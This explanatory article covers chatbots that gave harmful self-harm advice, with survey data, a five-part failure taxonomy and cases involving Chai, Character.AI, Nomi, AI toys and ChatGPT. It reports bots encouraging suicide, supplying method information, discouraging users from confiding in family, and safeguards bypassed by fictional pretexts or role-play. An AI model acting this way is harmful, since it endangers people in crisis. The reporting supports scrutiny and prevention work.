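# Chatbots that give harmful advice on self-harm, and entertainment bots released without safeguards

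## What the chatbots are and what counts as harmful advice

A chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. Current chatbots run on large language models, and more than a billion people a week use the best-known one, ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). Most people use chatbots for searches, schoolwork or office tasks, but some also write about loneliness, despair and thoughts of suicide. In a number of recorded cases, the chatbot has given information about methods, encouraged suicide, or failed to acknowledge the danger. Families have sued over deaths that followed. The products involved range from character apps sold as entertainment to the assistants that teenagers use for homework. A reader in distress can call or text 988, the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, in the United States, and elsewhere can call the local emergency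 number or a national crisis line.

### How a chatbot product is put together

These chatbots are built on a language model, a very large mathematical function. The developer (the organisation that trains the model) adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the function is good at predicting the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text. That text includes medical references, crime novels and many kinds of internet forum, so the raw model can continue almost any sort of writing, harmful or not. The developer then trains it further on sample conversations and on ratings of its replies, which teaches it to answer questions politely, decline some requests and point people towards a helpline.

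The deployer is the organisation that puts the model into a product and offers it to the public. For ChatGPT, the developer and deployer are the same company, OpenAI. A small start-up that makes companion chatbots, or a toy maker, more often rents a model through a programming interface (API) or downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy, run and alter. The developer of a rented model keeps control of its training and can impose terms of use, whereas a deployer can retrain an open-weight model to remove any caution the developer built in.

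The system prompt comes next. It consists of standing instructions, usually invisible to the user, that the deployer places before the first message. The deployer can use them to ask for short answers, rule out topics, or assign a persona, which is a character with a name, a temperament and perhaps a backstory. On some platforms, users write the personas. Character.AI hosts tens of millions of user-made characters, according to *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a study by Singapore's media regulator and the research group FAR.AI.

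The same study shows how much a persona can change a chatbot's behaviour. Simulated users in suicidal crisis talked to three Character.AI characters, all on one underlying model. When the users voiced suicidal thoughts but had no plan, the "bully" character averaged 4.6 instances of shaming per 20-turn conversation and the "best friend" 0.02. But the friend was not safer overall, because it averaged slightly more harmful behaviours than the bully once the users moved on to planning, though these were of a warmer kind.

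A language model retains nothing between replies. Each time the user sends a message, the product gives the model the system prompt, as much of the earlier transcript as fits, and the new message, and the model continues the text. In a long exchange, the transcript can be much longer than the deployer's instructions, so the user ends up supplying most of what the model works from.

A deployer may also add filters. These are usually classifiers, separate models that score a message or conversation for risk and can trigger a block or a helpline notice. Classifiers also make mistakes. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that some content got past ChatGPT's blocks, usually because the classifier had underestimated its severity. The deployer also decides which users get which version. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* explains that, since August 2026, the company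 has automatically placed users who appear to be under 18 in a separate version with stronger protections.

A harmful reply can therefore come from any of these layers, and testing the bare model is not enough to establish how the product behaves. Most outside evaluators still test through the API. Transluce, a research group that evaluates AI systems, needed privileged access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to study how the API versions differ from the apps consumers use.

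### Three sorts of bot, and why people confide in them

A general assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Grok, is meant for any task. An entertainment bot, such as a role-play character, a talking toy or a novelty bot on a website, is meant for fun. Companion apps such as Replika, Nomi, Chai and Character.AI are entertainment bots built for a continuing personal relationship. These categories describe what the deployer is selling, but people often use the bots for other purposes. The Jed Foundation, an American suicide-prevention charity, and the research company Surgo Health surveyed more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24. Twelve percent had used generative AI for their mental health, and 69% of those had used tools not designed for the purpose.

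Scientific American attributes part of chatbots' appeal to their constant availability, seemingly empathetic conversation and air of confidence. But the Jed and Surgo survey suggests that a lack of better options matters at least as much. Of the young people who had turned to AI for their mental health, 65% said they had no one they trusted to confide in. Those whose caregivers had not supported them when they asked for help, or who did not know that professional help was possible, were two to three times as likely to have used AI this way. Privacy is also part of the appeal. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a national study in which 63% of the young people who took such problems to a chatbot had told nobody about it.

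These reasons hold even if the bot is bad at support, so they also apply to products that nobody designed for it. A role-play character also answers at three in the morning, sounds interested and does not tell a parent. Fiction may make disclosure easier, because a user can try out a frightening thought as a line in a story.

### How many people use them, and how many disclose suicidal thoughts

Chatbot use is now common among American children. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) draws on a nationally representative survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. Among teenagers, 77% had used AI in their free time and 47% did so at least weekly. Among nine-year-olds, 36% had used AI in their free time, although the most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13.

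Figures for emotional use vary with the wording of the question. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), based on a Pew Research Center survey from autumn 2025, found that 12% of US teenagers had got emotional support or advice from a chatbot, 16% had used one for casual conversation and 47% had used one for fun. The study that HealthDay covered asked 12- to 21-year-olds whether they had turned to chatbots for help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, and 19.2% said they had, compared with 13.1% in a survey by the research organisation RAND a year earlier.

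Other surveys give much higher and much lower figures. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports on a Jed Foundation survey of 5,500 pupils. Nearly two-thirds used chatbots for schoolwork and also either as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. That definition is broad enough to include a boy who kept asking ChatGPT whether a chemistry test would ruin his grades. The pupils also came from 21 schools and districts already enrolled with the charity (The Jed Foundation, 2026), so they are not a national sample. In England, Sandle's *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (2026) gives a figure of nearly 3% of adolescents surveyed, while Times Higher Education's *One in four students turn to AI chatbots for mental health help* (2026) reports that one in four students in a University of Bath study sought such help from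 chatbots. Averaging these figures would be a mistake. For American adolescents, between a tenth and a fifth seems a fair estimate, and the share is probably rising.

In February 2026, 10% of US adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Among adults under 30, one in five sought emotional support from chatbots (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). User counts for companion apps are older and less complete. Liao and colleagues cite more than 20 million monthly users for Character.AI by 2024.

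In the Jed Foundation's school survey, pupils who used AI while in emotional distress were more likely to report a history of suicidal thoughts and attempts. Kayla Anderson, the psychologist who led the work, told NPR that the data cannot show whether chatbots contribute to the distress or distressed pupils seek them out. The practical implications for a deployer are similar in either case, because the users who confide in its chatbot include many at raised risk.

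OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) gives the most direct estimate of how often users disclose suicidal thoughts to a chatbot. About 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) applied the first figure to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time, which gives more than a million people a week. At a billion weekly users, the same rate would give 1.5 million.

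That last number is only a calculation from a rate that may have changed. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods improved. As in screening for a rare disease, when very few conversations are dangerous, even an accurate detector flags many harmless ones, and a stricter detector misses more of the dangerous ones. The figure also comes from the company's own systems, applied to conversations that outsiders cannot inspect. It is still good enough to establish the order of magnitude, which is large.

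OpenAI's figures put teenagers' average use of ChatGPT at under 15 minutes a day, with fewer than 2% using it for more than three hours at a stretch (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). The average is reassuring about typical use, but it gives little information about the long sessions in which the transcript comes to influence the chatbot more than the deployer's instructions do.

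### Ideation, planning and means

Clinicians distinguish suicidal ideation, meaning thoughts of suicide without a specific plan, from suicidal planning, in which the thoughts include a method, a time or preparations. Most people who experience ideation never attempt suicide, so much suicide research focuses on why a minority do.

Liao and colleagues base their account of harmful advice on two theories of suicide. According to the Interpersonal Theory of Suicide, people wish to die when they feel they don't belong and believe they are a burden to others, but they act on that wish only if they have acquired the capability to do so. In the Three-Step Theory, suicidal ideation begins with pain and hopelessness. It grows stronger when the pain outweighs the person's connection to other people or to some purpose, and it leads to an attempt when the person has the capacity to make one. That capacity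 is partly practical, and includes knowing how and having access to the means.

Access to means is whether the person has, or could easily get, what a plan requires. Prevention programmes strongly emphasise it because the most acute phase of a crisis is often short, and an obstacle that lasts through that phase, including a lack of knowledge, can save a life.

This is why prevention guidance treats the step from ideation to planning as critical. A person with ideation needs to be heard, asked directly about suicide and helped towards support. A person with a plan needs someone to establish how immediate the danger is, separate them from the means and involve other people quickly. A reply that offers only sympathetic listening might be enough for someone with ideation but would fail someone with a plan. Liao and colleagues argue that what users want from a chatbot also changes when they begin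 planning, from having their thoughts validated to obtaining lethal information.

The World Health Organization advises journalists covering suicide to leave out the method and location, avoid sensational or romantic language, and not present suicide as a solution or as the result of a single cause. It also advises them to say where help is available, and it favours stories of people who came through a crisis. Detailed coverage can prompt imitation, while stories of coping may protect readers. Most people who read about a method in a newspaper are in no danger, but a chatbot can give the same information to someone who has just disclosed a plan, and then answer follow-up questions.

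### Five kinds of failure

The harmful advice in the recorded cases and the tests is of five kinds. The first four roughly match behaviours in Liao and colleagues' scoring scheme.

1. *Giving method information.* The reply supplies or refines knowledge of how to die or to injure oneself, or fills a gap in a plan the user already has. A fictional frame makes no difference if the information is real.
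2. *Encouraging the act.* The reply approves of the plan, romanticises death, helps with preparations, or agrees that others would be better off.
3. *Missing the risk.* The reply passes over a disclosure or treats it as milder than it is. In one of the Singapore tests a simulated user announced that she was about to act, and Replika wished her a peaceful night.
4. *Drawing the person away from human help.* The bot offers itself in place of friends, family or professional care, or discourages the user from telling anyone.
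5. *Giving dangerous instructions unrelated to suicide.* Examples are a reckless dare put to a child, or unsafe medical or dietary advice. The exposure here is broad: a fifth of US adults get medical advice from chatbots, by the Pew Research Center's count, and a fifth get diet and fitness information.

One conversation often contains several of these failures. When companion apps gave method information in the planning-stage tests, they nearly always used romanticising language too. A bot can also avoid the first failure but commit the third, by refusing a question about methods and then changing the subject. Bots can even respond harmfully after recognising the danger. In another test, a Character.AI "therapist" answered a despairing man with contempt, although its record for the conversation contained an explicit acknowledgement of suicidal risk.

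A chatbot does not fail just by talking about suicide. Mental health first aid recommends asking someone plainly whether they are thinking of ending their life, and Liao and colleagues credited Claude and GPT-5.5 for each asking this in their first reply to a simulated 13-year-old.

The boundaries of these categories are somewhat unclear, particularly for the fourth. Only four of the six experts who reviewed the Singapore scheme accepted its definition of "substituting professional care", while at least five agreed on each of the other harmful behaviours. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable.

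## Recorded cases with companion apps, toys and novelty bots

Outsiders know about these cases from chat logs that a newspaper has read, tests by reporters and researchers, or lawsuits. Tests show what a bot will write, but the people running them are not in danger. In lawsuits, which concern real people, the family's lawyers choose which messages to quote.

### Chai and a death in Belgium

Chai is a companion app whose users pick a character, such as a "possessive girlfriend", or write their own. In 2023 its default character was Eliza. Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023) reported that Chai Research, which runs the app, had 5 million users and did not market it for mental health. The company had built its model by retraining GPT-J, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI.

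The man who died was in his thirties, with a wife, two young children and a job in health research. La Libre, the Belgian newspaper that first told his story, calls him Pierre in *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023). Over about two years he had become obsessed with climate change, withdrawn from his family and turned to religion. Long before he found the chatbot, his wife had once persuaded him to go to an emergency department, but the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to admit or treat him. In early 2023 he began writing to Eliza, morning and evening, and six weeks later he took his own life.

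Eliza agreed with almost everything he wrote. When he worried about what would happen to his wife and children, it replied that they were dead. It told him he loved it more than his wife and said they would live together in paradise. He suggested sacrificing himself if Eliza would look after the planet. In their last exchange, the bot asked why he had not died sooner if that was what he wanted, and then whether he still wished to join it. Pierre Dewitte, a researcher at KU Leuven, told another Belgian newspaper that the logs also contained concrete exchanges about how a person might die.

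Chai's founders accepted some responsibility. One of them told Vice that it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI, because Chai had done all the work to make the model "more emotional, fun and engaging". The company also added a feature that showed a helpful text underneath when a conversation touched on something unsafe, as social networks do. A notice of this kind does not change the bot's reply. Chai sent Vice a picture of a character answering a question about suicide with a hotline, but when Vice then tried the app and asked explicitly for help to die, the bot still gave information about methods.

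The Flemish newspaper De Standaard also tried the same technology and concluded that it can encourage suicide, according to the forum post *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide*. In September 2024, a year and a half after the hotline text appeared, Guido Scorza of Italy's data protection authority wrote that a Chai companion had encouraged him when he told it he was tired of living.

The most recent account of Chai's safeguards comes from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, which required four companion apps to describe what they had in place between July and September 2025. *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* lists Chai among the services that did not direct users to help when they detected self-harm in a message. But it also records Chai's statement that it passed such messages to a separate model, which provided "resources and de-escalation". These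 passages are hard to reconcile, and eSafety ran no tests that could resolve the discrepancy. Chai has since told eSafety that it redirects some harmful prompts in real time, and it has stopped offering free access in Australia.

The evidence for what Eliza wrote is good. La Libre read the conversations, which the family had found on Pierre's computer and phone, and printed the last one word for word. It is much harder to know what the replies caused. His widow and the psychiatrist he saw from time to time are convinced that he would be alive without the bot. But he had been unwell long before he installed the app, and the last exchange seems to refer to an earlier suicide attempt that the article does not otherwise explain.

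### Two teenagers on Character.AI

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, started using Character.AI in August 2023. Apple's App Store rated the app 12+ at the time, so she did not need a parent's approval. An honour-roll student who felt shut out by her friends, she confided in Hero, a character based on one in the video game Omori. Her mother told CBS News that she had noticed Juliana messaging more than usual and assumed she was texting friends. Her mother had also noticed that Juliana was struggling and had booked a therapist. Juliana took her own life in November 2023, about a week before the appointment.

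The Washington Post viewed 300 pages of her conversations for *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (2025). In the passages it quotes, Hero never approved of suicide. It offered sympathy and loyalty, suggested she tell people in her life how she felt, and advised her to see the therapist. When she wrote that there was no hope and that she was going to write a suicide letter, it asked her to stop and promised they would work through it together, "you and I". Its tone stayed optimistic as her messages grew darker.

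Juliana's parents allege that she told the app almost daily that she was thinking of harming herself, and that it never pointed her to crisis resources, alerted anyone or ended the chat. They allege that Hero instead kept encouraging her to come back. "She didn't need a pep talk, she needed immediate hospitalization," her mother told the Post. Hero's replies might have been adequate for a friend having a bad week, but Juliana was at greater risk, and nothing in the product detected the difference.

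Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who had struggled with his mental health, died in February 2024. He had spent hours talking to a chatbot based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and his mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he deceived his parents to get around their screen-time limits.

In the messages quoted in her lawsuit, the bot sometimes seemed to encourage suicide and sometimes discouraged it. In one message, which appears in ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, the bot asked him directly whether he had been considering suicide and said it would not love him any less for the answer. It also asked whether he had a plan, according to ABA Journal's *Her teenage son killed himself after talking to a chatbot*. He answered that he was considering something but had not worked out the details. The complaint alleges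 that the bot replied, "That's not a reason not to go through with it." In another message, it told him not to even consider suicide.

The direct question was a good one, but a person who asks it is supposed to act on the answer, and a role-play character can only continue the scene. The same bot could therefore ask the question, give a terrible reply and at another point plead with him to live, because all three suit a dramatic love story.

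The last conversation is the most disputed. Garcia alleges that the bot encouraged her son to die by telling him to "come home" to it as soon as possible. Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that "suicide was not mentioned" in that exchange. Meetali Jain, one of Garcia's lawyers, replied in an interview for *An AI chatbot told a user how to kill himself* (Guo, 2025) that people do not need the word to know what someone means. Jain is surely right about how people talk, and her point also shows a weakness in the safeguard the company later adopted. Character.AI told eSafety that it decides when to direct adult users to help by matching their messages against a list of terms. Such a list will miss a euphemism that the user and the character have shared for weeks.

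Character.AI announced the safeguard, a pop-up that directs users to a suicide-prevention lifeline, one day after Garcia sued in October 2024. By then the app had been available for about two years, and both teenagers had died. By 2025 the version for under-18s also had a classifier that checked the characters' replies, and the company has since removed the chat function for minors.

The evidence of the chatbot's replies is fairly strong in Juliana's case because a newspaper has seen the logs. In Sewell's case, the evidence is mainly screenshots and quotations in a complaint that the Social Media Victims Law Center (2024) filed with another legal group. The families settled before the allegations could be tested at trial. Some of the allegations concern motive, which chat logs cannot establish. For example, Garcia (2025) told a US Senate committee that the company had intentionally designed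 its bots to hook children by mirroring and validating their emotions.

The Social Media Victims Law Center (2025) filed the Peralta suit on 16 September 2025, along with two others. In one of the other two, the family of "Nina", a 14-year-old in New York who survived a suicide attempt, alleges that characters on the app tried to turn her against her mother by suggesting that her mother was mistreating her. Nina attempted suicide after her mother cut off her access to the app. If the account is accurate, taking a companion away from a dependent child carries its own risk, whether a parent or the deployer does it.

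### Nomi's two bots and what its maker has changed

Nomi is a companion app made by Glimpse AI, which advertises it as "an AI companion with memory and a soul". When Guo wrote about it for MIT Technology Review in February 2025, it had 120,000 downloads, compared with 51 million for Character.AI, according to market data.

Al Nowatzki, a 46-year-old podcaster in Minnesota, performs readings of his conversations with chatbots, which he pushes into absurd situations to see what they will do. He was not at risk himself. He had been talking to Erin, a chatbot girlfriend on the Nomi app, for five months, and had steered the story to a point where she was dead and speaking to him from the afterlife. When he wrote that he wanted to be where she was, the bot approved. It still approved after he spelled out that this would mean killing himself, and it gave him information about methods. It became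 more specific when he pressed it lightly, and told him outright to do it when he pretended to lose courage.

Nowatzki thought the bot might only have been playing its part in the ghost story he had written, so he tried again with a new bot, Crystal, on the default settings. He talked about despair and suicidal thoughts, and even without an elaborate plot, Crystal was recommending methods within six prompts.

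He had also switched on a new feature that lets the bot send messages unprompted. The next day he found two, both urging him to go through with it. One also praised his bravery and told him not to have second thoughts. This goes further than any of the other cases, because a notification could draw back someone who had closed the app and begun to calm down.

Nowatzki asked Glimpse AI for a hard stop whenever suicide came up, or at least a 988 message on every reply. A support specialist answered that the company did not want to censor its AI's "language and thoughts". Another representative told MIT Technology Review that the company was teaching its AI to listen and care, and suggested that malicious users could get around its "prosocial instincts". Neither announced a change. Nowatzki was barred from the company's Discord chat for a week. Guo looked through that chat and found that other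 users had raised the subject since at least 2023. One described a bot that had agreed to a suicide pact, then backed down when pressed.

Two later tests in Australia found much the same behaviour. The Conversation's *An AI companion chatbot is inciting self-harm, sexual violence and terror attacks* (2025) describes a conversation of less than 90 minutes between a researcher who studies AI companions and the free version of Nomi. When the researcher feigned guilt and suicidal thoughts, the bot encouraged suicide and gave detailed instructions. It then gave instructions for killing other people. The company replied that this was a "bad-faith jailbreak attempt", a deliberate effort to defeat the model's safeguards, and that any major model would yield to one. It added that several users had credited the app with saving their lives.

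The company is partly right. The researcher had set the character to an explicit role-play mode and opened with extreme material, so the test is poor evidence of what an ordinary user would see. But this defence does not apply to Crystal, which was on default settings and was talking to a user who mostly just talked about despair.

ABC's *We should kill him* (2025) describes the second test. Samuel McCarthy, an IT worker in Victoria, gave a Nomi bot an interest in violence, posed as a 15-year-old, and wrote that he hated his father and that the situation was real. The bot urged him to kill his father, explained how, and told him to injure himself too. McCarthy recorded his screen, which makes this one of the better-documented cases. The company did not respond to the reporters, although it had told them earlier that it had recently improved its core AI.

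By then the broadcaster had also heard from a youth counsellor whose 13-year-old client had allegedly had a similar experience with a chatbot (McLennan, 2025, *AI chatbots accused of encouraging teen suicide as experts sound alarm*). The counsellor used a false name to protect him. The account concerns a real child, but it is second-hand and much weaker evidence than a screen recording.

According to Glimpse AI's answers to eSafety, the company had seven staff between July and September 2025, none of them dedicated to safety. During that period, its terms of service did not specifically prohibit using the app to generate instructions for suicide, and it did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages. On half of its models, including its proprietary one, it did not check users' messages for self-harm at all. eSafety's report is inconsistent about how many models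 lacked such checks on their replies. One passage gives the share as 17%, and another gives it as 83%.

After that period the company added a hidden instruction to every Nomi to reject encouragement of self-harm. It also reported better detection of self-harm material and promised further age checks. The instruction is the first specific change on record, and it came at least seven months after Nowatzki's complaint. Whether it works is uncertain, because eSafety did not test it.

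### Dangerous instructions from toys and a recipe bot

AI toys are dolls, robots or stuffed animals with a chatbot inside, so their users may be too young to read. *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, published in November 2025 by the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, reports tests of four of them: a teddy bear called Kumma, a robot called Miko 3, a small plastic robot, and a stuffed rocket called Grok, which is unrelated to the general assistant of the same name. The makers aim these toys at children aged 3 to 12, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider.

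Some of the toys told testers where a child could find matches and other dangerous household objects. Miko 3 did so with the user's age set to five, according to The New York Times' *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills*. Kumma had the weakest protections. It told testers where to find a larger number of dangerous objects and gave "detailed instructions on how to light a match", according to the PIRG findings quoted by Combs (2025) in *AI toy dangers abound and parents should be vigilant, new report warns*.

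These toys did have safeguards. PIRG's testers credited some companies with making their toys behave better around children than chatbots made for adults do, but found that the protections varied and could at times "break down entirely" (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). After the report, Kumma's maker, FoloToy, suspended sales of the bear for a safety review and resumed them within weeks.

Adults did PIRG's testing, and the findings do not include an injured child. The results still should not be dismissed as the product of clever prompting, because a curious five-year-old may well ask where the matches are. An adult who gets the same answer from a general assistant learns nothing new and faces no danger, so a model that is reasonable to use in an assistant can be reckless to put in a toy.

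The New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave offered a chatbot, Savey Meal-bot, that turned a list of leftovers into a recipe. Customers typed in household products that were not food, and The Guardian reported in August 2023 that the bot had responded with cheerfully worded recipes for poisonous dishes, including a drink that would have given off a toxic gas. The supermarket blamed a small minority for using the tool inappropriately and promised to keep adjusting its controls. Users saw a notice that no human had reviewed the recipes.

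The evidence consists of recipes that users shared online, mostly as a joke. Users who deliberately typed in a cleaning product were unlikely to drink the result. The failure was easy to prevent because the supermarket knew which of its products were food and could have had the bot reject everything else.

### What the cases share and how they differ

In the companion cases, the bot presented itself as the person's closest companion. Eliza invited Pierre to join it, the character Sewell talked to allegedly asked him to come home, and even Hero, whose lines can be read as well-meaning, offered to solve things together with the user. These bots imitated human connection but could not call an ambulance or tell a parent.

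Most of them also went along with whatever the user brought. Nowatzki called Nomi a "yes-and" machine, after the rule in improvised theatre that actors accept what a partner proposes and build on it. The description also fits Eliza, but it fits Hero poorly because Hero did push back. This difference affects which safeguards would have helped. A filter that blocked information about methods would have stopped the worst of Nomi's replies, but it would have changed nothing in the conversations quoted from Juliana's phone, which lacked a referral to a crisis line or an alert to an adult.

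The three people who died were all in difficulty beforehand, and the evidence cannot show whether they would have lived without the app. The clearest demonstrations of what a bot will write come from tests by people who were never in danger. Those tests are still enough to show a defect, because a product that urges a user to die is defective whether or not that user is at risk.

The companies seem to have learned little from one another, as each acted only after a case of its own became public. Vice reported Chai's hotline text in March 2023, and Character.AI introduced its own pop-up 19 months later, after a lawsuit. In September 2025, Nomi was still not referring users to a helpline.

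No one knows how common such replies are. In the three months that eSafety examined, Character.AI confirmed 642 user reports about self-harm worldwide, Chai 28 and Nomi 2. These counts don't show which service is safest, because Character.AI has far more users and eSafety counted only reports of material that broke a service's own rules. Nomi's rules did not specifically forbid instructions for suicide. A person who has come to rely on a companion is also unlikely to report it. Juliana's family did not learn what she had been telling Hero until more than a year after her death.

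## Recorded cases with general assistants

ChatGPT and Gemini are general assistants, and they were not playing characters when the conversations below began. Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from lawsuits against OpenAI and Google. The best-documented suit is the one Adam Raine's parents brought.

### Adam Raine's seven months with ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from southern California, took his own life on 11 April 2025. He had begun using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for geometry, chemistry and Spanish, and then to learn the state's driving rules and compare universities. His parents found the conversations when they searched his devices, and in August 2025 they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The fullest account is the *First Amended Complaint* by the family's lawyers, Edelson PC. Tuquero (2025), reporting for the fact-checking site PolitiFact,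 also drew on parts of the transcripts that the family provided.

Adam began confiding in ChatGPT about two months after he started using it for homework. In late autumn he told it that he was lonely and anxious, and that he had felt nothing when his dog and his grandmother died. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and offered to talk more. This was a reasonable first reply to a sad teenager, though the lawyers object that it did not suggest a professional. In December, Adam wrote that when his anxiety got bad, it was calming to know that suicide was possible. ChatGPT replied that many people found solace in imagining an "escape hatch". That may be true, but it was a poor answer to a boy who had just disclosed suicidal thoughts. In the part the lawyers quote, ChatGPT did not ask how often he had these thoughts or whether he had a plan.

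The family alleges that from January 2025, Adam asked ChatGPT about methods and it gave him detailed information, sometimes with a crisis referral. On one occasion it withheld the information at first, then gave it after he offered a fictional pretext. The lawyers say ChatGPT had already suggested that pretext by offering to help if he was asking for a piece of writing. In the same message, it told him it was there for him if his reasons were personal.

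ChatGPT's replies acknowledged the danger. In March, when Adam asked whether it would consider him suicidal, it replied that he was describing suicidal ideation, then that the steps he had taken made it more serious. When he said he would act that night, it suggested reaching out for help and continued the conversation. By the lawyers' account, he made four attempts between 22 March and 4 April and told ChatGPT about all of them. Its replies were inconsistent. After one attempt, it warned him that he was in serious medical danger even if he felt fine. After another, it advised him on how to hide a visible injury. When he sent pictures of fresh wounds, it gave first-aid advice but dropped the subject when he made light of them.

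Adam also told ChatGPT that he had leaned towards his mother so that she would see an injury, and that she had not reacted. "You're not invisible to me," it replied. A few days later, after a difficult talk between Adam and his mother, ChatGPT said it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain. He then wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plan in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and proposed making their conversation "the first place where someone actually sees you".

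This is the worst exchange in the complaint, because Adam was describing a way to be rescued. ChatGPT told him they could keep it between the two of them, a choice no competent adult would have offered him. It also offered to help him think about who might be safe to tell, so a charitable reader could take the reply as a clumsy attempt to get him to talk instead of waiting to be found.

The family alleges that in his last week, ChatGPT responded almost admiringly to his plan. When he worried that his parents would blame themselves, it told him that he did not "owe them survival" and offered to help him write a note. In the final hours it assessed a photograph of his preparations and offered to improve them, but also invited him to talk about why he was asking. If the quotations are accurate, ChatGPT gave method information, encouraged the act and drew him away from human help, often in the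 same warm tone it had used when helping with his chemistry homework.

The lawyers also present figures that they attribute to OpenAI's systems. ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. OpenAI's classifier flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. Adam's use also grew, to an average of 3.7 hours a day by March.

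More than half of the flagged messages scored 50% or lower, which is weak evidence on its own, but OpenAI could assess the messages together. Twenty-three high-confidence flags on the account of a user whose age the product's memory had stored as 16 are a much stronger signal than one flag on an unknown adult's account. The photograph from his last night scored 0% for self-harm risk. A classifier that assessed the picture without the previous months of conversation could miss a risk that those conversations made obvious. The lawyers allege that OpenAI's systems never stopped any of his conversations.

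### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded in court on 25 November 2025. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company as saying that a full reading of the chats shows the death was "not caused by ChatGPT". According to the filing, ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. The company's lawyers added that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using ChatGPT, and that he had told it that people around him ignored his cries for help. They also argued that he had obtained detailed information about suicide elsewhere, including from another AI platform.

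The third part of OpenAI's defence is misuse. Its terms prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, the company argued that Adam had repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past its warnings.

OpenAI's count of referrals is plausible, though another count is lower. The Washington Post analysed his account data, which the family's lawyers had provided, and counted 74 warnings against suicide and 243 mentions by ChatGPT of a single method, according to Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*. The two counts may use different definitions, since advice to speak to a trusted person is not necessarily a warning. By either count, ChatGPT did more than urge him on. But neither count is much of a defence, because in the exchanges the lawyers quote, the referral often came just before or after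 harmful content. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a charity concerned with children's safety online, told Tuquero that mentioning a hotline while the conversation continues does not interrupt it.

The family's own filing supports OpenAI on Adam's history. It quotes a message in which he wrote that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, so ChatGPT did not give him the idea. But his history doesn't excuse what came next. The safeguards are meant for people who have had suicidal thoughts for years, and Adam had told ChatGPT about his.

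The misuse argument is the weakest of the three, because a suicidal person breaks a rule against using a product for suicide just by being honest with it. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" and complained that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". Some outsiders accepted part of OpenAI's version. Psychiatric Times' *The Trial of ChatGPT* (2025), a commentary for clinicians, described an adolescent who had learned to bypass the guardrails, though the complaint alleges that ChatGPT taught him how.

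OpenAI does face a difficulty here, because novelists also ask dark questions, and an assistant that refused them all would be less useful. But Adam had spent months describing his own suicidal thoughts in his chats before he offered the pretext, so ChatGPT should not have accepted it.

Outsiders still cannot judge how typical the quoted messages are. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the original complaint used "selective portions" of the chats and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. In December it added that the family wanted to keep only part of them sealed. More context could considerably change how typical the messages appear, but it is hard to imagine context that would make the advice about his mother acceptable.

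### Later cases

Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, including those of the Shamblin, Lacey and Enneking families. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that brings many of these cases with other firms, had filed a dozen before it added four more on 14 October 2026. Some of the allegations repeat, but they don't all describe the same failures.

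The family of Amaurie Lacey, a 17-year-old who died in June 2025, alleges that ChatGPT gave him practical information about a suicide method and told him it was there to help however it could. In India, police said that two women aged 18 and 20 who died together in March 2026 had used ChatGPT to look for similar information. This is weaker evidence because their searches don't show how ChatGPT replied, and it may have refused.

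**Encouragement.** Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who had just finished a master's degree in Texas, died in July 2025. According to his family's account, reported by Tuquero, he first used ChatGPT for homework and recipes, and the exchanges became intensely emotional after OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model that Adam also used. He and the chatbot eventually told each other "I love you". The family alleges that shortly before his death, ChatGPT sent him messages praising his readiness to die. The progression resembles that of a companion app, although ChatGPT was not sold to him as one. OpenAI had noticed this possibility while testing GPT-4o, and warned that users might form social relationships with the model and feel less need for human contact.

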